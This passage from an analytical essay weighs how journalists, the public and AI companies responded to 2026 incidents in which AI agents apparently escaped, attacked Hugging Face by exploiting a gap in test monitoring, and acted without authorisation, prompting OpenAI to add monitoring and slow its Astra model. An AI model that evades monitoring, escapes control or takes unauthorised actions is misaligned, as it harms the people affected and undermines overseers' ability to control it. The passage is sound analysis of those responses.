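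Journalists and the companies' own staff, at least, showed little sign of habituation by early December. But new incidents kept appearing, so we can't tell how long people would have paid attention without them. In the Twitter study, people took years to stop remarking on unusual weather, whereas the agent incidents had been in the news for less than five months. Polls had found little change in the public's expectations of AI by September.

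### Several causes at once

It is hard to say how much of the response was due to the incidents, because AI systems were becoming more capable at the same time. OpenAI's August report gives the Hugging Face attack and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as separate reasons for stronger safeguards, so the company might have tightened its rules that summer even if no agent had escaped. By 10 August, it had slowed some work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a developer slowing a model over cybersecurity concerns.

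Warnings from people inside the industry increased over the same months. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's new caution followed resignations and viral warnings from former researchers, as well as the news about its agents. The incidents may have prompted some of these warnings and so affected the companies indirectly. But many of those who spoke out were probably already worried, and the incidents may mainly have made others listen.

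The dates and details help a little in linking these responses to particular incidents. The Hugging Face attack very probably led OpenAI to add the new monitoring of tests, because the monitoring covers the gap that the agents had exploited. The decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to attribute, since OpenAI was also responding to that model's own unauthorised behaviour. Amodei's November delay is harder still, because he denied that any one incident caused it.

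The incidents are also weak evidence about the effects of everyday harms. In its report, OpenAI attributes its new measures to what its agents did and what its next models could do, and doesn't mention scams, fake videos or students who cheat. Dealing with those harms for years may have made the company slower to notice the first warnings or quicker to react to the later ones, but the report contains no evidence of either effect.

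The known incidents may not be typical. Until Australia's rules take effect, companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Companies probably took the incidents that became public more seriously than the rest, because victims and journalists were watching. Complacency would be easiest to find in the episodes that staff reviewed and closed as harmless.
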